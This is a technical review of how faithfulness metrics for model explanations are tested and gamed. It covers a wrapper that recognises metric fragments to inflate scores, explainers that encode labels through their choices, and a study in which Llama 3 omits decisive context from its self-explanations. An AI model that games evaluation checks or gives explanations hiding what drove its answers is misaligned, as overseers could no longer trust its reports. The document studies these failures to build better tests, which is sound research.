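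Zhou and Shah also compared each explanation with human ratings of how positive each word is, and the search came second to LIME. This ranking is evidence about how the model works only if the model relies on the words that people find emotional, as Zhou and Shah assume. Without that assumption, the comparison measures how plausible the explanations are to people.

The most informative test used planted words. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, so that the original words could not predict them, and then planted clues to the label. Some reviews got an extra word such as "excellent" or "terrible", and others got a whole sentence. In a third version, small words changed with the label, so that for instance "a", "an" and "the" all became "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A model trained on such data can do well only by using the clues. Precision is the share of planted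 words that an explainer puts at the top of its ranking, counting as many top places as there are planted words:

| Clue | Labels with a clue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Added word | Positive only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Added sentence | Both | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Added sentence | Positive only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
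| Changed small words | Both | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Changed small words | Positive only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The search clearly won only when positive reviews contained an extra sentence and negative ones did not. Deleting that sentence turns a positive review into the kind of text the model has learned to call negative. When both positive and negative reviews contain an added sentence, deleting "I like this movie." from a positive review does not insert "Not worth the money!", so the result still lacks the sentence the model has learned to associate with negative reviews.

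The gradient had the worst target score of any real explainer, at 0.218. But it did best when Zhou and Shah measured how far down each explainer's ranking they had to go to find every word of a planted sentence. With clues for both labels, they had to go through the top 37% of words on average for the gradient and 64% for the search. This suggests that the target score doesn't track how well an explainer finds what a model uses.

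Zhou and Shah conclude that their findings largely dispel the worry about Goodhart's law. On this model, optimising for the scores did little visible harm compared with using LIME. But if a measure was only loosely tied to the mechanism, making it a target cannot weaken that tie much. Zhou and Shah also kept the model fixed, whereas Hsia and colleagues raised the scores by altering it.

### Deleted words and unfamiliar texts

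Deleting words produces texts such as "triumph beautiful its", which rarely appear in the ordinary reviews a model is trained on. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this problem but don't address it in their paper. It matters more when explanations are chosen by searching for high scores, because the search will select explanations that score well due to the model's behaviour on strange inputs.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had already run such searches. Even a crude method, which drew random sets of words and kept the highest-scoring one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. They then trained models with copies of the texts added to each batch, with most of the words hidden. This made such texts familiar to the models and high comprehensiveness scores harder to reach. The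 random search's score fell by up to 24 points, on a scale where 100 is full confidence. Part of a high score on an ordinary model may therefore come from how easily texts with hidden words confuse it.

In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an explainer replaces the word with a placeholder to see how the model's confidence changes. The model never saw the placeholder in training, so its confidence on it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers training started from. Every explanation then compares the model's confidence on the real word with this largely accidental value. Hase and colleagues write that with the altered training, researchers "should be comfortable optimizing" for both scores.

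Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, combined such training with Zhou and Shah's beam search. In half of each training batch, they masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all. Across 16 datasets, the models did as well as usual on complete texts, and a statistical test generally did not detect the masked texts as unfamiliar. They scored each explanation by how much faster the model's performance fell when they masked the words it marked as important instead of random words. On film reviews, the search scored 56.4, a form of occlusion 51.6 and integrated gradients 31.8. On a set of artificial reasoning questions, the scores were 41.1, 40.2 and 40.3. Occlusion occasionally scored higher than the search on other datasets, because beam search only approximates the best answer.

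When Madsen and colleagues express the film-review score as a percentage of the theoretical best, the search gets 187%. The theoretical best assumes that removing the words an explanation picks out can at most leave the model with no evidence. The search exceeded it by choosing words whose removal pushed the model towards the wrong label. This may be legitimate in a mixed review, where removing the praise leaves the criticism. But the search could also have found a way to fool the model, and the score would be the same in both cases.

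Madsen and colleagues call their model indirectly "inherently explainable", arguing that anyone can now measure faithfulness with little computation and optimise for it. This follows only if their score actually measures faithfulness. Using familiar inputs removes one reason to distrust the score, but Hsia and colleagues object that such repairs still give no positive reason to think it is useful. There is also no single natural way to remove part of an input. For images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explainers depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels, so the best explanation under one replacement rule may not be the best under another.

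### Every metric has a winner and every explainer has a metric

Zhou and Shah draw a general lesson that they call the definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines an explainer, namely the one that searches for the highest score. In the other direction, any explainer d defines a metric that it wins:

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

Any explainer d can be turned into a score by rating an explanation e as minus its distance from the one d would give. The explainer d then always gets zero, the highest possible score. If someone built the score from LIME and announced that LIME was the best explainer, everyone would recognise the argument as circular. Zhou and Shah argue that, in theory, any such idea can be used either to define an explainer or to test one. They suggest that researchers have seldom used comprehensiveness and sufficiency as definitions largely because they assumed the best-scoring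 explanation would be too hard to find, and the beam search shows that it is not.

The duality is so easy to satisfy that even an explainer that always highlights the first word of a text has a metric on which it scores best. A top score therefore matters only if there is a separate reason to care about the metric, and the mathematics doesn't provide one. Zhou and Shah suggest that researchers should study the underlying ideas directly, whether they serve as explainers or metrics, and ask whether some are better suited to explaining models. They admit that nobody has the formal tools for this yet.

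Recent papers often test explainers on the same properties the explainers were built to satisfy. Some explainers guarantee that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a blank one. Researchers also use this sum as a test, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that explainers with the guarantee "pass trivially". *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an image explainer on approximations of two deletion-style metrics and presents its improvement on faithfulness metrics as a finding. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest. It derives an explanation that would be optimal on ten metrics at once, calls it a "ground truth", trains an explainer towards it and reports the best average rank on the same ten metrics. Such results show that the training worked. The proof in *DeepFaith* also assumes that one explanation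 can be best for every choice of deletions, which is doubtful when either of two words could substitute for the other.

Another response is to accept the circularity and state exactly what the score covers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful relative to a stated set of input changes only if its scores predict the effects of those changes within a stated margin and the model was trained on inputs with such changes. Faithfulness in this sense describes how the model behaves when words are removed. People can test that description and sometimes use it, but it doesn't show which computation produced the behaviour.

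### Why accuracy on labelled data is different

Researchers also score models by their accuracy on labelled test data, and they don't consider this circular. According to Zhou and Shah, the difference is that the model doesn't have access to the test labels. For example, a model under test receives a photograph of a mole but not the diagnosis, which the evaluator compares with the model's prediction. If the model also received the diagnosis, it could copy it and get every case right.

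An explainer is usually like a model that can see the test answers, because the evaluator has no information that the explainer lacks. To compute comprehensiveness, an evaluator needs the text, the model and the explanation. The explainer already has the text and the model, so it can compute the score of any explanation it might give and return the one with the highest score.

Zhou and Shah's formal definition of solving a metric does not capture this, because it does not cover access to the score. Accuracy also has a perfect solution, the list of correct labels. The metric is protected because the model cannot work out its score while choosing its answers.

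Zhou and Shah knew which of the planted words carried the clue. Neither the explainers nor the model had this information, so no explainer could search for the explanation with the highest precision. This may be why the test revealed a weakness that the other metrics missed. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies this idea to the metrics themselves. It edits models so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful, then counts how often a metric scores the faithful one higher.

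Hiding the answer from an explainer is not enough if the test measures the wrong thing. If an evaluator hides the words that people marked as important, recovering them shows only that the explainer is plausible. Repeated testing can also make a hidden answer less useful, because a developer who tries hundreds of explainers on the same planted clues and keeps the best has started to optimise against that answer. And, as Zhou and Shah concede, researchers can test only for the kinds of clue they know how to plant.

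For models in ordinary use, where nobody planted anything, Zhou and Shah recommend measuring "demonstrable utility", meaning whether an explanation improves some practical result, such as finding a misleading pattern in the data or helping a person decide. They cite studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations do this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared three faithfulness metrics for image explanations with a measure of practical usefulness, and all three predicted it poorly, so a high score does not seem to be good evidence of utility either.

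## How can a score rise when the explanation gets no better?

Zhou and Shah found that optimising explanations for high scores did little visible harm while the model stayed fixed. Hsia and colleagues instead kept the explanations and changed the model. Randomly chosen highlights got a better comprehensiveness score on the changed model than LIME's highlights had on the original, although the changed model still labelled whole texts as before.

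### A model that recognises the test

Both scores use the whole document, the highlighted words alone and the remainder, but users only submit whole documents. The two kinds of fragment are easy to spot, since a fragment like "I this movie. The" looks nothing like a review. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around the model that exploits this difference in two steps:

1. A second neural network, the case detector, classifies the input as a whole document, highlighted words or a remainder. For fragments, it also predicts which label the model gave the whole document.
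2. The wrapper passes whole documents to the original model and returns its answer unchanged. For the highlighted words of a positive review it returns a confidence of 1 in "positive", and for the remainder of a positive review it returns 0.

Training the detector requires cutting up every training text according to the explainer's highlights, so each pairing of model and explainer needs its own detector.

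Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model classifies it as positive with confidence 0.7, and the explanation marks "like", "acting", "is" and "great".

| | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the whole review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence on the highlighted words | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Confidence on the remainder | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7 |
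| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 |

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so their paper gives 0.1 and 0.3 in the last row. The wrapped model's two scores are the best possible for a model that starts at 0.7.

They then tried the wrapper on the film reviews from the ERASER benchmark, counting the top 10% of words as the explanation:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, wrapped model |
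|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random highlights | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The model labelled reviews equally well in every row, with or without the wrapper. Sufficiency changed by at most 0.02 for the three real explainers, because it was already close to its best value.

The paper prints the same random-row figures for a second collection of texts, so they warrant some caution. However, a separate chart for the film reviews is consistent with them. Without the randomly highlighted words, the model's average confidence was 94.8% before the wrapper was added and 3% afterwards.

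The wrapped model is a different model from the original, and the score describes its behaviour correctly, because its confidence does collapse when those words are removed. But once the detector has recognised a whole review, the original model labels it exactly as before, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.89 comes entirely from texts that no user submits. Hase and colleagues had shown that a model's response to such texts can depend on chance factors in training. With the wrapper, a developer can also choose that response.

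Hsia and colleagues argue that this is more than cheating, because a benchmark is meant to inspire people to optimise for it, and doing so should produce something useful. For example, lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, required advances in computer vision. Their wrapper gets near-perfect scores without any advance in explanation. They concede that the wrapper might not work with explainers whose fragments look like natural text, since its detector has to recognise the fragments.

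A change to a model could also shift the scores without anyone intending it to. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how pruning, which removes parts of a language model, affects the faithfulness of its explanations. A pruned model might respond differently to fragments of text but much as before to whole texts. We can't tell this apart from a real change in faithfulness using the two scores alone.

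### Highlights that carry the answer

An explainer can also get a good score by passing on the answer. Some systems train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few parts of it, and a predictor has to predict the label from those parts. An accurate predictor doesn't show that the selector found the important parts, because the selector may be signalling the label through which parts it picks.

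In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a system of this kind, called L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let the selector pick one pixel per image. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, although one pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The selector had identified the digit and used the pixel's position as a code, which the predictor had learned to read. This is called encoding, where the explainer conveys the answer through its choice of which part to select rather than through what that part contains. Hsia and colleagues give an example for text, in which the selector highlights a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

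Jethani and colleagues prove that training can favour such codes. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many parts as labels, and training penalises the system for each part it selects. Then the best solution never selects more than one part.

A subtler kind of encoding leaves out the input that determines which other inputs matter. For example, when a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the right image but highlight only the image, so the doctor doesn't see why it was relevant.

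Jethani and colleagues designed a metric, EVAL-X, to detect encoding. They train a separate evaluator to predict the true labels from inputs in which each part has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible parts carry no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from their contents. It is then given only the parts that an explainer selected. On the single pixels that L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

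They also built an explainer, REAL-X, by training a selector with a predictor that learns from inputs with parts hidden at random. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X. A small drop is expected because the explainer and the metric use nearly the same objective. Better evidence comes from artificial data in which one known variable determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X selected that variable every time, while the rival systems did so in 24% to 62% of cases.

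### Two ways past the evaluator

Hsia and colleagues found two simple schemes that get good EVAL-X scores without identifying which words the model used. They counted an explanation as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the original model's.

The first scheme compares how often each word in the training reviews appears under each label. Given a new review, it gets the model's label and highlights the words most typical of that label. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, against 92.5% for the model, which was enough to pass. With longer highlights, the evaluator matched the model's accuracy.

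The second scheme tries words from the review on the evaluator until one gets the model's label, then highlights that word. The evaluator's label then matches the model's, whatever the word means. Someone without access to the evaluator can train substitutes, because the recipe is public and the data are the model's own training set. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes and chose highlights by combining their votes. These highlights passed once they were 50 words long.

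The word-counting scheme is an imperfect example of encoding, because when it highlights "superb" in a positive review, the evaluator is right to treat the word as evidence that the review is positive. The scheme fails as an explanation because it never checks whether "superb" influenced the model. EVAL-X tests only whether the highlighted words predict the label, so it doesn't check this either. The second scheme is more damaging because it can highlight a meaningless word, as long as the evaluator mistakenly treats that word as evidence for the label.

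### Defining and detecting encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition. An explanation encodes if, for some of the selections it makes,

P(label | contents of the selected parts, and the fact that the explainer selected them) ≠ P(label | contents of the selected parts)

So once somebody knows what the highlighted parts contain, learning that the explainer chose them should not reveal anything more about the label.

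One of their examples uses three fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. If the third coin shows 1, the label copies the first coin 90% of the time. If it shows 0, the label copies the second coin 90% of the time. An explainer looks at the third coin and then shows only the coin that matters. Suppose it shows that the first coin is 1:

- From the coin's value alone, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if the first coin matters) and 0.5 (if it doesn't).
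- Given that the explainer chose to show this coin, the probability is 0.9.

The choice carries extra information, so the explanation encodes. It hides the third coin, just as the selector in the medical example hid the troponin result.

Here EVAL-X gives a higher score to the explanation that encodes. Puli and colleagues score explanations by the average logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to the true label, so 0 is perfect and −0.69 is no better than a 50/50 guess. The encoding explanation scores −0.44, while an explanation that always shows the third coin, which doesn't encode, scores −0.69.

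They also prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This proof and Hsia and colleagues' result can both hold, because the proof assumes a perfect evaluator and no limit on the length of the explanation. Real evaluators make mistakes, and people usually want short explanations. Hsia and colleagues also measured accuracy, which counts a probability of 0.51 for the right label as a full success, whereas the proof concerns log-probabilities, which keep rising as that probability rises.

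To improve on EVAL-X, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the explainer's choice, beyond the contents it shows)

They set the weight α to 20 and tested the new metric on images made of four patches. A coloured patch determines whether the upper or the lower animal picture sets the label, "cat" or "dog".

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
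|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the picture that sets the label | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the picture that sets the label | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

STRIPE-X ranks the two encoding explanations below the other two, but EVAL-X does not. STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X. For every image in the collection, REAL-X showed only the picture that determined the label when it was limited to one patch.

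In another test, Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short texts such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either ended the text or told the reader to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model to label the film review and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied to the film. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the minimum for an explanation that doesn't encode.

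STRIPE-X therefore fixes part of the problem. It flags a known kind of encoding well, but there are three reasons not to treat its score as a measure of faithfulness.

The guarantee holds only if α is large enough, and the necessary size depends on how strongly an explanation encodes, so no fixed value, including 20, is sure to catch every explanation that encodes weakly. A large α also magnifies errors in estimating the penalty, which can give a bad score to an explanation that doesn't encode.

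STRIPE-X also relies on trained models, including the EVAL-X evaluator. Puli and colleagues show that with a badly trained evaluator, a pure-noise explanation can get a perfect EVAL-X score. Hsia and colleagues' second scheme deliberately searches for such errors. Puli and colleagues leave optimising explanations for STRIPE-X to future work, so it is unclear how reliable the metric would be under a similar search.

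An explanation can avoid encoding and still be useless. An explainer that always highlights the first word of a text doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. In the table, always showing the lower picture scores higher than showing the picture that set the label, although many users would probably learn more from the latter.

Neither EVAL-X nor STRIPE-X is vulnerable to the wrapper, because both give the fragments to the evaluator instead of the model under study. The drawback is that their information about the model comes only from its answers to whole inputs.

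### Removing parts and retraining

A more common response to unfamiliar fragments is to train the model on similar ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. The accuracy of a model trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Models trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way still reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

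Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds on this result. An explainer ranks the pixels in every training and test image. The researchers then replace the top-ranked pixels and train new models on the modified images. The more accuracy falls, the better the explainer's score. By this standard, several popular explainers, including the gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

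Retraining from scratch gets rid of any wrapper, but Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one anybody wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but reply that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information.

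That last possibility is a serious problem because it can give a correct explanation a poor score. Suppose the mole detector relies entirely on surgical ink, and an explainer correctly highlights the ink. The researchers remove the ink from every photograph and retrain. The new model learns to judge moles by their shape and does nearly as well, so the explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing larger and larger shares of the image and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. A drop would show that some of the information was redundant, but not whether the original model had used the ink or the shape.

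A retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. If those positions reveal the label, accuracy stays high and ROAR underrates the explainer. When researchers instead retrain on the highlighted parts, this information makes an encoding explainer look good, which is why Jethani and colleagues rejected retraining as a way to detect encoding. ROAR also fails on the three coins. Puli and colleagues prove that it gives its best score to the explanation that hides the third coin, because the remaining coins carry no information about the label.

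*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring an explanation usually improves its ROAR score. Blurring a map of important pixels uses no information about the model, so it can't make the map more informative about it. But in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three collections of images, blurring lowered the retrained model's accuracy, which ROAR counts as an improvement. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems. Some of the differences were small.

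The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels contain similar information. A retrained model can cope with scattered holes much better than with one large gap, and blurred maps produce larger gaps. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any explainer. Retrained models reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. ROAR would rate the random rectangle as a far better explanation than the random pixels, though neither contains any information about a model.

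Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both train the model with masked inputs, so researchers don't have to retrain it and can test the same model that people will use. Madsen and colleagues list three faults of ROAR that this removes: the computation needed for retraining, the leaking of the correct label and the switch to a different model. But the method can't assess a finished model that developers trained without masking.

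Masked training also doesn't rule out a wrapper. Hsia and colleagues trained their case detector on exactly the fragments that the metrics use, so a wrapped model arguably meets even the training requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Training on fragments makes a model's response to them less accidental, but that response still need not match how the model handles whole texts.

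### Newer removal tests

Researchers have kept looking for less disruptive ways to remove information. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside the ordinary ones. The soft versions randomly blank out some of the numbers that represent a word inside the model, rather than deleting the word. The share blanked out depends on the word's importance score. This keeps every word in place, but ordinary models aren't trained on partly blanked-out words either.

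*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a removal score intended to stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs. To test it, the paper adds increasing amounts of random noise to an explainer's output, so the correct order from best to worst is known in advance. The new score recovered this order better than existing ones on images, text and time series. This is good evidence that the score can detect noise, but it doesn't show whether blurring would inflate the score, since blurring makes a map smoother instead of noisier.

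For images, the choice of filler for the missing pixels remains a problem. *Back to the Baseline* proves that it matters even for a linear model, which is simple enough to understand completely because it just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the filler is zero, occlusion and integrated gradients are among the explainers with the best possible deletion score for such a model, but if the filler is random noise added to the pixels, the plain gradient is among the best for the same model instead.

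The paper also compares deletion with insertion, which starts from an image made only of filler and restores the most important pixels first. Insertion ranks explainers more consistently, but 80% of its score comes from images that are still far from natural. None of the existing fillers in the study removed information well while keeping the images natural. With most of them, the model confidently predicted an object even when the whole image was filler.

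Work on language models still uses these scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six models, but notes that deleting words can produce unfamiliar inputs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a deletion test that counts how often the model's answer flips and ignores smaller changes in confidence. The wrapper would still score well on this test, because it flips the answer whenever it detects that the highlighted words are missing.

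*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises image explanations directly for the insertion and deletion scores. Earlier work had found these scores sensitive to how the pixels are altered, so the paper evaluates the explanations with two kinds of alteration. An explanation that does well on both is less likely to owe its score to a quirk of one. This is a reasonable precaution against accidents, but a developer who knew both alterations could train a case detector to recognise each.

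## Does using several measures at once solve the problem?

Each measure discussed so far has its own weakness, so a natural response is to use several at once. An explanation that exploits a quirk in one measure may do badly on another, and one that does well on all of them seems hard to fake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly recommends evaluating an explainer on several measures, as different from each other as possible, and reporting where they disagree.

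Using several measures works best if they mostly agree about which explanations are good and fail for different reasons. Neither condition holds reliably. The same paper cites a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that an explainer that comes first on one measure often comes last on another. Several measures can also fail together, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper suggests, because a model that recognises altered inputs could distort any score that depends on those inputs.

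### Three measures and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues show how far measures can disagree, using a model small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, A, B, C and D, and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing A lowers the score by 12, removing B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. When only two inputs are present, the score is 1 with A and B, 7 with B and C, 6 with C and D, and 5 with A and D.

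Infidelity, used alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measures how well the numbers in an explanation predict changes in the model's score. If an explanation gives feature A a 12, removing A should lower the score by 12.

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Lower is better. In this example the average covers the four removals of a single input. For the other two measures, each explanation's two top-scoring inputs count as marked:

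| Importance of A, B, C, D | Marked inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one input but scores worst on the other two measures, because A and B add almost nothing to the model's score without C and D. Adding an input never lowers that score, so the model isn't especially strange.

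Averaging doesn't help much either. The second explanation has the best average rank across the three measures, yet it puts A, the input whose removal does the most damage, in third place.

### An explainer trained on ten metrics

Guo and colleagues try to avoid the choice with DeepFaith, their explainer trained on ten metrics. Their proof assumes an ideal explanation in which, whenever one set of inputs has a higher total importance score than another, removing the higher-scoring set must lower the model's output at least as much as removing the other.

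The four-input model has no such explanation. To match the single removals, A must score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than D, so A and B together must outscore C and D. But the model loses 19 points when C and D are removed and only 14 when A and B are removed, so C and D together must also outscore A and B. This kind of conflict can arise whenever inputs matter in combination, as the adjectives in a film review often do.

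In practice, DeepFaith only approximates the supposed optimum. Guo and colleagues run existing explainers on each input (fourteen for photographs), then discard near-duplicates and any explanation that falls below a threshold on any of the ten metrics. They train a network to imitate the remaining explanations. Later in training, they shift the emphasis to a second objective, making the total importance of a set of input features correlate with the effect of removing them.

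They tested DeepFaith on twelve tasks and ranked it against the other explainers on each metric. Its average rank was between 1.8 and 4.4, the best or joint best on every task. Occlusion tied with it on both tasks that used news articles. An explainer that was optimal on every metric would have an average rank of 1. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, the version published in 2026, says in its abstract that the explainer outperforms all earlier ones on all the metrics, but the ranks from 2025 do not support that.

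Ranks also don't show how good the scores are. One of the ten metrics, faithfulness correlation, closely resembles the second training objective. On this metric, where a perfect score is 1, DeepFaith got 0.788 on a small model of health data but 0.026 on a model that classifies ImageNet photographs. For the photographs, the importance DeepFaith assigned to a set of patches was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing them.

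Training of this kind can show that a single fast explainer does fairly well on ten metrics together, which is a useful engineering result, but it can't show that the explanations match the model's mechanism. The same ten metrics selected the training examples and judged the results, and all ten compare the model's outputs on whole and altered inputs. If they share a flaw, such as sensitivity to the model's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, none of them would detect it. The finished explainer also runs without using the model, so if a developer changed the model, DeepFaith would keep giving the same explanations until somebody retrained it.

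### Do gains on one measure carry over to the others?

A more informative experiment is to train for one measure and check the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, did this with chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. They used three fairly small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. Their six measures were:

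- **Early answering:** cut off part of the reasoning.
- **Adding a mistake:** replace a word in the reasoning with its opposite.
- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword part of the reasoning without changing its meaning.
- **CC-SHAP:** check whether the same words in the question matter to the reasoning and to the answer.
- **Forgetting:** train the model to unlearn what one step of the reasoning says, and see whether its answer changes.

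If the model relied on the reasoning, its confidence in its answer should fall in the first three tests and stay the same in the paraphrasing test.

For each question, the model wrote 40 chains of thought, and the team scored them on one target measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Every measure except CC-SHAP served as a target. The table counts the combinations of model, training method and measures in which a score other than the target rose:

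| Target of training | Measures checked | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the first four | Forgetting | 40 of 48 |
| Forgetting | The other five, science questions | 24 of 30 |
| Forgetting | The other five, logic questions | 23 of 25 |
| Any of the first four | The other three of the four, science questions | 45 of 72 |
| Any of the first four | The other three of the four, logic questions | 51 of 72 |

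If training had no systematic effect on the other measures, about 36 of the 72 scores would rise by chance, so 45 is not many. The first four measures all alter the written reasoning, so one might have expected them to agree most closely.

Sun and colleagues conclude that forgetting is the more reliable target, but the counts support this only weakly. Training for forgetting improved the other measures in 23 of 25 cases, but that count leaves out one model and training method that did exceptionally badly. With it included, the count is 24 of 30, or 80%, while training for the other measures improved forgetting 83% of the time. The size of the gains supports their conclusion better, since training for some of the other measures improved forgetting far less than training for it directly did.

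The clearest conflict is between the measures based on adding a mistake and on paraphrasing. On the science questions, training for the first lowered scores on the second in all six combinations of model and training method. This is probably because a model scores well on the first by changing its answer when the text changes and on the second by keeping its answer, so becoming more sensitive to every edit raises one score and lowers the other.

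The team also tried to combine the benefits by merging pairs of models trained for different measures. One merged model raised early answering from 0.12 to 0.38 and filler from 0.15 to 0.38. But all six merged models did worse on paraphrasing than the original, including the three made with a model trained for paraphrasing. Reporting only an average of the four measures would have hidden this decline.

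Large gains did not always come from better reasoning. In eight cases where only the score for adding a mistake rose sharply, training had mostly made the text shorter. In another case, a model had to choose which of four wheels would stop a car quickest, and it wrongly chose the one with wet brake pads both before and after training. Its new reasoning was that water increases friction by acting as "a bonding agent", and its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. False physics can still be a faithful explanation if the model relied on it. The higher score is some evidence that it did, because the answer now depends more on the text, but the score doesn't show how the model used the text.

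Sun and colleagues do not claim that their measures are valid. When a gain on one measure carries over to another, the two measures have something in common, but it could as easily be general sensitivity to the text as faithfulness.

### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreements by splitting a measure into three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, including these four:

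| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the marked parts | A large fall in the model's score | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The marked parts alone | A small fall | Only one comparison |
| Infidelity | Many altered inputs | A predicted fall close to the actual one | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of parts, replaced together | Larger falls for sets with higher total importance | Correlation |

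Shanklin and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it means, and highlighting a word doesn't make that clear. If an explainer marks "superb" in a film review, the highlight could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. They therefore call faithfulness "incompletely specified" and say that the use of an explanation should determine what it means.

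They reject the idea that the measures are just imperfect readings of one quantity. The four-input example supports them, because every number in it is exact and the measures still disagree. They are less sure about the filler for missing parts, which *Back to the Baseline* found can change how image explainers rank. They think the filler could be a real choice about what to measure or just a source of error, depending on the setting.

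### Why was this applicant refused?

Credit refusals in the US are a good test of whether the use of an explanation can settle these choices. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. Under official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the Bureau advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

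Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. Starting from that profile, it switches one factor at a time to the applicant's value, in every possible order, and averages how much each switch adds to the predicted risk of default. The factors with the largest averages go into the notice.

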